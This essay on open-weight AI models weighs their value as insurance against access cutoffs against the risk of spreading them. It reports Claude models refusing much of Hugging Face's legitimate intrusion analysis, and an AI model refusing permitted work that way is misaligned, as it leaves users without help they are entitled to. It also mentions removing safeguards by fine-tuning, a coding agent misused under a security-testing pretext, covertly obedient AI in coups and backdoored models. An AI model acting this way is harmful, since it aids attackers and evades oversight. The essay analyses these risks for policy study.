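# Open model weights as insurance against losing access to AI, and the risk of spreading them

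## What open weights are and how access to AI can be cut off

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and modify. Most people instead use AI through services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, where the developer keeps the model to itself and customers send it requests over the internet. Because those customers have no copy of the model, the developer or its home government can end their access. Some governments and firms regard open-weight models as insurance because nobody can cut off a user who has already downloaded one, but this also means that nobody can cut off a criminal who has done so.

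The problem is most serious for countries without a leading AI developer, which is nearly all of them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which the fifty top-ranked models all come from the United States or China. Those two countries also control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced systems.

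### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A language model turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers, called weights, stored in a file, and turns the result back into text one short piece at a time. The weights begin as random values, and during training the developer's computers adjust them repeatedly until the model predicts text well. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) defines weights partly by the fact that anyone who has them and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Other open-weight models are far smaller, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some fit on a personal device.

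Running a finished model, which is called inference, doesn't change its weights and costs very little compared with training. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that more than thirty countries and international bodies helped guide. Anyone who obtains the weights avoids that expense and pays only for the computers that run them.

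Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might use it to improve a model's medical notes, or a ministry to add a language that the developer neglected. It can also remove behaviour that the developer added on purpose, such as refusing to help attack a computer network. These refusals are part of the developer's safeguards against misuse. The other safeguards operate outside the model: filters on what goes in and out, staff and software that watch for abuse, and bans on offending accounts. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without those outside safeguards and can try to remove the refusals through fine-tuning.

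Most developers who publish a model's weights withhold the training data and training code, so outsiders can run and modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Many people call such models "open source", although the term usually implies more than the developer has released.

### From online service to public download

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the ways developers can share a model from fully closed to fully open. At the closed end, the developer uses the model only in-house. The next step is a chatbot that people use through a website or an app. Businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. Some developers also let API customers fine-tune the model, but keep the fine-tuned version themselves. In all of these cases the model is closed, meaning that the developer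 keeps the weights and others can use the model only through the developer's service, if at all.

The policy researcher Shevlane named this approach "structured access". As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes it, the developer offers the model's abilities through an interface it controls, so that it can enforce rules, watch what users do and revoke their access.

With private hosting, the supplier installs a closed model in the customer's own data centre. Google Cloud offers its Gemini models this way, on equipment that is either connected to Google or "air-gapped", meaning it has no link to outside networks. The air-gapped version became generally available in August 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2025) listed three Singapore government agencies among its early users. The customer's data stays in the building, but the model remains Google's product, and the customer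 has no right to copy it or pass it on.

Weight escrow would fall between private hosting and public download. A third party would keep a copy of closed weights and hand it over only if agreed conditions were met.

Anyone can download the weights of the most open models. Some developers ask users to register first, or release the weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, as Meta did with its Llama models. The licence gives the developer grounds to sue a company that breaks it, but it doesn't stop the company's downloaded copy from working.

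### Who can cut off access, and by what means

An access cutoff is a decision by a developer or government that ends or limits others' use of a model without their consent. The developer has the most precise tools. It can block one account or every account in a country, or withdraw a model altogether, even from customers who built products on it.

A provider can also leave the account open but have the model refuse certain tasks. Users may not recognise this as a cutoff until they need one of those tasks done. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. After an intrusion into its systems in July 2026, its staff asked two Claude models to help analyse the attack. The models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an exploit like launching one. Hugging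 Face finished the analysis with an open-weight model.

Many businesses use closed models through a cloud company, which rents out computers and resells access to other firms' models. The cloud company is one more party that can close a customer's account, and going through it gives no protection against the others. If a government orders the developer to stop supplying a model, the cloud company's customers lose it too, because the developer is legally required to comply.

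Governments act mainly through export law. In the United States the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for a product with immediate effect and without the public consultation that a new rule would need. In June 2026 such a letter led Anthropic to suspend its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all users. Rozenshtein separates three things that an order of this kind might try to control, and the difference matters a good deal to a foreign user:

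- The weights themselves are the easiest fit for export law. But a customer of an online service never receives them, so a control on weights alone would barely touch that customer. It would reach the developer's own foreign employees.
- Particular outputs, such as working attack code, may count as controlled "technology", because US rules define that word to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items.
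- Access to the running model is the broadest target and the most doubtful in law. The United States has not traditionally treated foreign use of online software as an export, and the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access.

According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's commerce ministry proposed rules in October 2026 to control the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology. Foreign customers could still use these models through APIs, websites and apps, but a foreign company that wanted to install one on its own machines might need Beijing's permission. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases. The short-lived US rule of January 2025 on model weights likewise applied only to closed models.

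### Why nobody can recall published weights

Those gaps reflect what a government can enforce. Once a file is on many computers in many countries, its developer has no way to find and delete every copy. Download sites can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual misusers, but a determined person can get the file from someone who kept it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional", meaning that a developer can open a closed model later but can never reverse the release. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which has a stake in openness because it publishes open-weight models.

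*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares weights to encryption software and contrasts both with uranium-enrichment centrifuges, which inspectors can count. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption, but the knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the controls. The comparison is limited because the largest AI models, unlike encryption software, can't run on just any laptop.

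Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's control over how the model is used, which helps both honest users and misusers. A developer that runs its model as a service can observe what people do with it, which lets it spot attackers but also means that a foreign ministry's confidential questions pass through its computers. It can change the model overnight, to repair a flaw or to remove an ability that a customer relies on. It can also close the account of a criminal gang, or of a hospital in a country that has fallen out with Washington. Publication ends all of these powers together. The developer has no technical way to give them up over the hospital but keep them over the gang, because both use the same file and the developer no longer knows who has it.

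The protection has limits that its supporters sometimes overlook. It covers only the version already on the user's disk, and the developer may not publish the next one. A user who relied on the download site and never made a copy can get only what the site still offers. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of lawfully obtained weights, along with the capacity to run them. Someone who runs downloaded weights on rented cloud computers no longer depends on the developer but still depends on the cloud company.

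### Two questions for every arrangement

These arrangements differ in whether the supplier can take the model back from its user and whether anyone can stop people from misusing it. Under an ideal arrangement, the supplier could not take the model back, but someone could still stop misuse.

| Arrangement | Where the weights are | Can the supplier take the model back? | Can anyone stop a misuser? |
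|---|---|---|---|
| App, website or API | With the developer or its cloud company | Yes | Yes, once the developer notices |
| Private hosting | In the customer's data centre, on the supplier's terms | Depends on the contract and any technical locks | The customer can; the supplier can only if it keeps some control |
| Public download | On any number of computers | No | Not by acting on the model |

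Developers of online services can cut off users who misuse them, but may not catch the misuse until it is well under way. In 2025, a state-sponsored group got Anthropic's coding agent to help attack roughly thirty organisations by presenting the work as security testing. Thieves could also copy closed weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case by December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

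Private hosting is harder to classify. A supplier cannot remotely switch off an air-gapped machine, but it can let a licence expire, stop sending updates or build in a lock that needs periodic renewal. Whether the supplier can cut off access could therefore depend on the contract, even for the same model.

For public download, the "no" in the last column applies only to the model. Police can still arrest people, software companies can repair the weaknesses that attackers exploit, and laboratories that make DNA to order can screen out dangerous sequences. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends controls on the chips that run models, which are physical and easier to trace. The proliferation risk, meaning the added chance of serious harm because more people, including malicious ones, can run and alter a capable model, depends largely on how well these other defences work. The relevant measure for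 any single release is its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what existing models, theft and other tools already make possible. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases that each add little risk can together add a lot.

### Continuity, bargaining power and the spread of power

Supporters of open weights often call the benefit "sovereignty". Woodward and Rogoyski point out that people have used this word for everything from complete self-sufficiency to a preference for local suppliers. The word covers at least three separate benefits, which do not always occur together.

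Continuity of service means that work goes on after a cutoff. It depends on a fallback, a model the user can still run when the usual one is gone. A fallback also helps when no one has chosen to cut off access, for instance if a network fails or a developer goes bankrupt. It does not have to be as good as the model it replaces. Woodward and Rogoyski think that much routine cyber defence, such as sorting through activity logs or reviewing code, does not need the best model available. The fallback's weights do not have to be published either, since a private copy that the supplier cannot disable would work just as well.

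Bargaining power is the ability to refuse a supplier's terms. A government that controls access to AI can set conditions for continuing it, and the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. A customer with a good alternative can hold out for better terms, even if it never uses the alternative. In satellite navigation, for example, the United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and European governments paid for their own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. The bargaining value of an AI fallback depends heavily on the lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. A fallback that is years out of date may keep an office running without giving the customer any bargaining power.

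Distributing power over AI more widely matters more to society as a whole than to any one customer. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Kostanyan, who works for the open-weight developer Reflection, reports that three providers account for about 88 per cent of US businesses' API use. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights give more countries and companies the means to develop, test and govern AI. Giving an ally a private copy of a closed model provides continued access, and perhaps some leverage, but leaves power about as concentrated. Publishing the weights does not guarantee that power will spread either. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese open-weight models uncritically exchange one dependency for another.

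A society has to accept less risk to provide continued access to AI than to spread power widely. A supplier can provide continued access to a hospital or an allied government that it has checked beforehand. To spread power widely, it has to let strangers hold the weights. Some of them may misuse the weights, and nobody could then stop them.

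## The theoretical case that widely held weights protect users and dilute power

Open weights insure their users against losing access to AI, so we can calculate when that insurance is worthwhile. Supporters also claim that if many people hold copies of capable models, a small group will find it harder to use AI to dominate everyone else. That claim depends on how people would gain and lose power once AI does much of their work, and we have far less data for estimating that.

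### What a fallback is worth

A fallback costs money every year but pays off only during a cutoff. Its average value per year is:

V = p × D × L × c − K

- p is the chance of a cutoff in any one year.
- D is the length of the cutoff in months.
- L is the loss per month for a user with no fallback.
- c is the share of that loss that the fallback avoids, from 0 to 1.
- K is the yearly cost of keeping the fallback ready.

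Suppose, for illustration, that a government faces a 20 per cent chance of a cutoff each year (p = 0.2), that a cutoff lasts two months (D = 2) and that each month without AI costs the country $500 million (L). Its fallback avoids 60 per cent of the loss (c = 0.6) and costs $40 million a year (K). A cutoff would cost $1 billion without the fallback, which would save $600 million of that. The saving averages $120 million a year, or $80 million after subtracting the cost of the fallback. The fallback would be worth having if it avoided more than a fifth of the loss (c > 0.2).

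The result is less comfortable if one of the other numbers changes:

| Change to the example | Value per year |
|---|---|
| None | $80 million |
| The cutoff lasts 19 days | −$2 million |
| The yearly chance of a cutoff is 5 per cent | −$10 million |
| The fallback costs $150 million a year | −$30 million |

Anthropic's foreign customers went without Claude Fable 5 for nineteen days in 2026, according to the dates Woodward and Rogoyski give. A fallback that took a week to start would do even worse in such a short interruption, so K has to cover regular tests as well as computers. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state would pay tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for its own infrastructure to run models for government and critical services. If a government spent $200 million on equipment that lasted five years, the equipment alone would use up the $40 million a year in the example.

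The least certain number is p, because there have been too few cutoffs of leading models to estimate a rate. Multiplying L by D also overstates the cost of a long cutoff, since users find other suppliers or go back to older methods as the weeks pass. But V is an average, and insurance buyers usually care about more than the average. Households pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back, because they could not afford to lose the house. A hospital network might accept a V slightly below zero for the same reason.

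The share c depends on what the user needs the model for. An older model can translate letters or summarise files nearly as well as a new one. In cyber defence, though, the attacker's model matters as much as the defender's. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, expects attackers to get near-leading AI by stealing models, using open weights or bypassing a closed model's safeguards, so a country with weaker AI accepts a security deficit. Hedlin cites an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Woodward and Rogoyski call a model that trails the frontier "a floor, not parity". *Against Comparative Advantage* similarly advises countries such as Germany and Japan to build a domestic model as an "always-on fallback" but to prioritise keeping access to the best American models.

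The formula also assumes that the fallback still works when the main service does not. A second American online service would keep a business going if its first supplier went bankrupt, but a single US government order could stop both. If the fallback had an even chance of surviving the cause of the cutoff, the average saving in the example would drop from $120 million to $60 million, and V from $80 million to $20 million. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* accordingly lists using AI from several countries as one of its four strategies.

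A downloaded copy on the user's own computers does better on this count, but it could still fail if someone planted a backdoor during training that makes the model misbehave when it receives a particular signal. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out that a team can retrain an open-weight model and confirm that the tested behaviour has improved, but this does not show that every backdoor is gone.

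The main advantages of public weights over a private copy of a closed model are a lower price and not needing anyone's permission. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, whose author also co-wrote the Center for a New American Security's index, covers 40 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China that disclose their approach. Seventeen teams built their models from scratch, 19 started from an existing open-weight model and four did both. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs single-digit millions of dollars, a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

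### Threats that nobody carries out

A supplier can profit from the possibility of a cutoff without imposing one. Woodward and Rogoyski draw here on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how states use their position at the hub of a global network, such as the one that carries messages between banks. Such a state can cut off a rival, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through the network, which they call the panopticon effect. A customer that runs a model on its own machines is much less exposed to both.

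The earlier example shows how much a fallback could change a negotiation. Suppose the supplier's government demands a concession and threatens a two-month cutoff. A customer with no fallback stands to lose $1 billion, so it is better off accepting any demand that costs less. With the fallback, it stands to lose $400 million and can refuse any demand that costs more than that. The fallback therefore reduces the most the government could extract by $600 million, provided that the customer fully believes the threat.

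V leaves out all of this. A customer that gave in to every demand would never be cut off, so its p would be zero and the formula would give the fallback a value of minus $40 million a year. Yet each concession would be a loss the customer suffered because it had no fallback.

Governments have spent tens of billions of dollars to avoid depending on America's GPS. Europe built Galileo, China built its own system, and Russia revived the one it had. Woodward and Rogoyski think the possibility that Washington might deny access to GPS was enough to prompt this spending, because no assurance to the contrary was fully credible. They consider AI suppliers' assurances even weaker, since private firms also owe duties to shareholders and creditors. Downloading published weights is a far cheaper way to avoid dependence than launching satellites, but they warn that states relying on Chinese releases are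 exposed if Beijing changes course.

### How spreading AI could spread power

The philosopher Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), asked whether openness would stop one group from capturing the benefits of extremely advanced AI. By openness he mostly meant publishing source code, algorithms and scientific results, since few people then thought about weights. Developers with the same algorithms differ only in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the lead and no single one is likely to pull far ahead.

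He added that computing power is a less erratic source of advantage than scientific insight. Many countries have some, anyone with money can buy it, and governments can control it to a degree, whereas one small laboratory may make a breakthrough. Openness would therefore tend to keep influence over AI in line with existing wealth and political power. Whether that is attractive depends on one's view of how wealth and power are now distributed.

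Bostrom also described a case in which openness has the opposite effect. If computing power is already plentiful and only one more idea is needed to build a vastly more capable system, openness lets any small group succeed by finding that idea. In a closed world, each group has to make all the discoveries itself, which favours large organisations. He thought the closer competition under openness would, on balance, increase the danger to humanity's survival, because a leader with rivals just behind it cannot pause for safety work without risking its lead.

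Compared with the openness he had in mind, publishing weights spreads the use of AI more thoroughly, because the recipient doesn't have to pay for training, but it does less to spread the ability to build the next model. His remark about commitment applies to both kinds of openness. A developer that can stop being open when it matters most has not credibly promised to share the benefits of advanced AI, and publishing one model does not bind it to publish the next.

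In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders, and that those people can refuse. AI systems that surpassed top human experts and could control robots might do the work instead. A leader could then seize power with systems that openly obey one person, with systems that secretly do so, or with exclusive access to AI that excels at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

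Open weights are most relevant to the risk of exclusive access to AI. Davidson and colleagues argue that if everyone had the same AI abilities, different groups could keep each other in check. A few people have often been enough to carry out a coup when nobody else stepped in. In 1967, for example, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow as training costs rise, AI speeds up AI research and governments merge projects for security reasons. Within a company, executives could demand versions that have no safeguards and that their own staff are not allowed to use.

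Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing most AI abilities widely. They would give hacking abilities first to the people who secure critical systems, and would keep military abilities from the public but put them under several government bodies. They do not argue for publishing weights, and access through an online service would often meet their aim. But the person trying to seize power may be the one who runs the service, and could cut everyone else off at the decisive moment. People who had already downloaded a capable model would still have it.

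Gladstein trains activists to use AI with the Human Rights Foundation. His essay *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026) starts with the people who have the least power, using the example of a dissident who has one night to plan a protest. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them from the company and a spy can steal them. Running a model on her own laptop avoids these risks. Closed services also generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, a requirement that by his account excludes billions of people. Activists he has worked with have used AI to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down.

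His evidence is personal experience, without a comparison to activists who worked without AI. A government can block the website or seize the laptop, though he writes that nobody can stop a person from downloading a model. He acknowledges that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants that activists need. Even so, he identifies privacy as a benefit missing from the insurance formula, since it is useful every day, whether or not access is ever cut off.

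### Computing power as the bottleneck

If weights are free, the computers that run them become the scarce resource. This follows from Bostrom's own reasoning, and it counts against the hope that publishing weights will spread power. If two groups have the same model but one can run a thousand times as many copies, that group has more power. Davidson and colleagues calculate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a human-level system, assuming each copy needed about as much computation as a human brain. Extra computing power can also improve each copy's answers by giving it longer to reason. They cite OpenAI's o1 model, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from around 20 to around 80 per cent when it used more computing power per question.

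National programmes have not closed this gap. The European Union plans four to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each, while Woodward and Rogoyski put one American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at about 550,000. About 70 per cent of the government-backed projects in the Center for a New American Security's index involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. Gladstein reports that Nvidia has acquired Hugging Face, so even the distribution of weights now depends partly on a chip company.

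How much this matters depends on what the holder wants. A hospital needs enough copies for its own staff, and those copies are just as useful if someone else is running a million. In *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng compares open models to the Linux operating system, which no nation controls and nobody can stop another nation from using. He accepts that full independence is impractical, because there are no good substitutes for chips that American firms design and Taiwan manufactures. But a chip embargo works more slowly than an access cutoff. A developer can end an online service within a day, whereas an export ban leaves the chips already in a country's data centres running unless the maker has built in a way to disable them.

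Most of the insurance argument therefore holds despite the objection, at least for users who can get the hardware that the larger models need. The objection is a much stronger reason to doubt that widely held weights dilute power. In a contest where running more copies of a model brings more success, such as searching millions of computers for weaknesses, publishing the weights favours whoever owns the most chips.

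### Usurpers can download weights too

Anyone planning to seize power can also use published weights, but this gives little extra help to the people Davidson and colleagues worry about most. The head of a leading AI company, or of the government that oversees it, already has access to models at least as good as any the public can download, and publishing weights helps everyone else catch up.

The calculation is different for a ruler whose country has no leading developer, because a closed service's safeguards may stop such a ruler from using it to plan mass arrests. Davidson and colleagues count technically enforced terms of service among the few protections that a leader cannot remove alone. But a ruler who holds the weights can retrain the model to obey. Governments are among the best-resourced actors, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated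 among well-resourced actors because running and adapting these models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

In Gladstein's example, then, the police may be running the same model as the dissident on thousands more machines. This gives them a large advantage in surveillance, because each extra copy can read more messages, but it helps them less against a plan that one person made in private on one laptop. Open weights could help careful dissidents hide while helping the state watch everyone else, and we cannot tell from the theory which effect is larger. The answer depends partly on the marginal risk, which is how much open weights add to what the ruler can already do with older models and ordinary software.

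Davidson and colleagues propose sorting abilities by danger, which would avoid some of this trade-off. A company can do that with an online service by giving customers different permissions, but it can't do that with a published model.

### Models that never become public

The model most useful to a usurper may be one that outsiders have never seen. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and when Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025, companies did not have to tell the public how capable those models were. Governments may also want to keep the most capable models closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes signs of a tiered policy, in which developers may publish models up to some level of capability while the most advanced remain protected as national security assets. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, only approved American institutions and certain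 trusted partners had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026.

A short lag is less reassuring if progress speeds up. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's forecast of a 40 per cent chance that progress will suddenly accelerate once AI can do all of AI research. In that scenario, better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, within four months, which they compare to the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The forecast is one researcher's judgement, but if it is roughly right, a group that kept its model secret for four months could get so far ahead that the best public weights would be of little use against it.

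Outsiders are still better off with a somewhat weaker model than with none. They can look for flaws in government and military software that an insider might exploit, and they keep up the skills needed to examine someone else's system. This argument holds only while the gap between the models is small. Against a secret model, Davidson and colleagues rely more on disclosure. Companies would have to tell employees, auditors and legislators from all major parties what their internal models can do, and give several independent groups access to those models. These measures could work with or without public weights.

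### States, firms and individuals

States have the most to gain from open weights as insurance. They have large losses to avoid, can afford computers and staff, and are the most likely to face political demands. Open weights let them keep routine work going and refuse some of those demands. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* says that even countries with open models may want assured access to frontier AI for a limited set of exceptional capabilities. Open weights can provide that only if a leading developer publishes its best model.

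A firm's cheapest fallback is often a contract with a second supplier. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that AI models have become infrastructure and that every sophisticated operator of infrastructure avoids depending on one source. Open weights are worth the extra trouble mainly when one event could cut off every closed supplier at once, as an export order could for a foreign firm. The World Economic Forum article compares dependence on a few providers to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a fault at one security company disrupted computers around the world. A popular open-weight model can create the same problem. Tse and colleagues note that its flaws pass into every product built on it and that nobody can make all the users install a correction. Firms also have little reason to pay for a wider distribution of power, since most of the benefit would go to other people.

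If no closed service will accept her payment, or she cannot safely use one, Gladstein's dissident is in effect permanently cut off, so in the formula p = 1 and D = 12. If the model is free and she already owns the laptop, K is close to zero, so even a weak model with a low c is worth having. It will not make her as powerful as the state, but she can work without a company or a ministry reading her questions.

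## The theoretical case that spreading weights is dangerous

A criminal gang can download the same file that lets a dissident work in private. How dangerous that is depends on what the gang can do with the model that it couldn't do before, and on whether its targets can use the same model to protect themselves. A published model could also do harm without any criminal involved, if it had bad goals that nobody discovered until thousands of people had installed it.

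### What a release adds to existing dangers

Marginal risk compares two chances of harm:

marginal risk = chance of harm with the release − chance of harm without it

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk that releasing them adds. If a disaster has a 0.10 per cent chance of happening in a given year without the release and a 0.13 per cent chance with it, the marginal risk is 0.03 percentage points. An open model might give accurate facts about a dangerous virus, but so might a web search. They reviewed seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing emails to biological weapons, and found that six were incomplete as evidence of added risk.

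The chance of harm without the release is hard to estimate, because people seeking to misuse a model would still have other sources of help. If an equally capable model is already free to download, releasing another changes little. If a rival developer is going to publish one in six months, the release brings the danger forward. In the example, this adds half a year's risk, or 0.015 points, and gives defenders six months less to prepare.

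People also misuse closed models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic blocked scientists whose work with its models could have supported such weapons. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this ability to block users. A comparison with open models should therefore count only the misuse that closed services fail to stop. That amount is uncertain because a request to search a program for weaknesses can look the same from an attacker as from a security team.

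A state with skilled hackers may steal a model's weights if the developer doesn't publish them, so publication adds little to what that state can do. It adds far more to what a small gang can do, because the gang probably couldn't steal the weights itself and a state would have little reason to share them.

This way of counting can go wrong when several developers use it at once. Suppose two developers are each about to publish an equally dangerous model. Each sees that the other's model will be available anyway, concludes that its own marginal risk is zero, and publishes. Yet together the releases add the full 0.03 points. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, therefore advise researchers to ignore the likelihood that someone else will publish and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice is easier for a government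 or professional body to follow than for a lone developer, whose restraint may achieve nothing if its rivals publish.

Small increases also add up. Ten releases that each added 0.03 points would raise the yearly chance in the example from 0.10 to 0.40 per cent, even though no single release would look alarming. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to a frog in slowly heating water. It proposes setting a tolerable level of risk first and measuring each release against that level.

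Tse and colleagues match the amount of testing to a model's distance from the best closed models. An open model that surpasses them would face the strictest checks, and one well below them would face light ones. If closed models improve quickly, the standard rises with them, so an open model could qualify for light checks and still be more dangerous than any model from two years earlier. Tse and colleagues partly deal with this by adding fixed "red lines" for dangers such as biological weapons, and a developer would suspend the release of any model that crossed one.

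### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Marginal risk can be negative, because a release may help defenders more than attackers. Scholars of international relations use the term "offence-defence balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending. Shevlane and Dafoe applied the idea to published research. They expect publication to give the most help to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to use the research but not to produce it themselves. This zone is wide for model weights because running a model costs much less than training one. It can also grow after release. As Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model. People with little expertise can then run it.

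Defenders benefit only if the release helps them find a remedy they would otherwise have missed and enough people then adopt it. Sometimes no remedy exists. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a uranium centrifuge blueprint, which helps people build bombs without helping anyone build better bunkers.

Software is a favorable case for defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Software companies can also use an AI model that is good at finding flaws to search and repair their own programs. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed, or one hospital that hasn't installed the patch.

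Much therefore depends on who gets the model first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, had strong abilities of the same kind about five months later. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, though they add that the model can also help defenders. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. GLM-5.3 makes both assumptions less likely to hold.

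Defenders need much longer in biology. Scientists still have no vaccine against HIV, and even a promising vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and distributed before it protects a population. A model that helped someone make a virus more infectious might give vaccine researchers the same knowledge, but they could need years to turn it into protection. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Governments can screen DNA orders and stockpile medicines, but neither measure depends on publishing a model's weights.

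Attackers need materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as knowledge to make a biological weapon. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies, from early 2024 or before, in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. But by 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons, and added safeguards before releasing them.

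Some misuse exploits ordinary trust. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice by phone. A company can warn its staff, but people will keep recognising each other by voice because it is so useful. For reasons like this, they tentatively conclude that publishing makes misuse worse for a significant fraction of AI research. They left out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress, which might still justify publishing.

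### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Even if defenders have the advantage in most fields, one field with a cheap way to kill millions could outweigh the rest. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

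His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop a small group from acting.
- Countries have no dependable way to solve global problems together.
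- People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

The expected number of attackers is the number of people able to attack multiplied by the share who would. Suppose one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction if they could make one. If 10,000 people have the ability, the expected number of attackers is 0.01. If an AI model gives the ability to 10 million people, the expected number rises to 10, even though nobody's motives have changed.

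The number of attackers a society can survive depends on the damage each one does. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb, and thinks most cities might escape destruction. If the same team could instead release a disease that killed billions, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team would need to succeed.

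Published weights would create this kind of danger only if the model supplied the last thing attackers lacked. If they still needed rare materials or years of laboratory practice, the number of people able to attack would grow far less. Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had yet to see data showing a rise in the harm that small groups can do with guns, germs, hacking or similar means. He also warned that extreme cases lead to bad laws. The lack of a past trend is weak evidence about a new technology, but his warning about laws is persuasive here, because Bostrom thinks full protection would need policing strong enough to watch everyone in real time. Whoever ran that system would hold the sort of power that supporters of open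 weights want to dilute.

Bostrom also suggests a narrower measure for biology. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that the public would not own the machines. A closed AI model works in much the same way, and its customers depend on the provider as biologists would depend on those companies.

### The July 2026 exchange

In July 2026 AI companies argued publicly over several of these points. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the immediate cause was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against such models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the administration not to restrict them.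 Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not.

The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that altered versions are hard to trace. They still think openness may be one of the most important paths to safety, for three main reasons. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and rehearse attacks. Many teams examining a model are more likely to find its flaws and develop safeguards, as happened with open-source software. If everyone relies on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure, because thieves might break in or the model might fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

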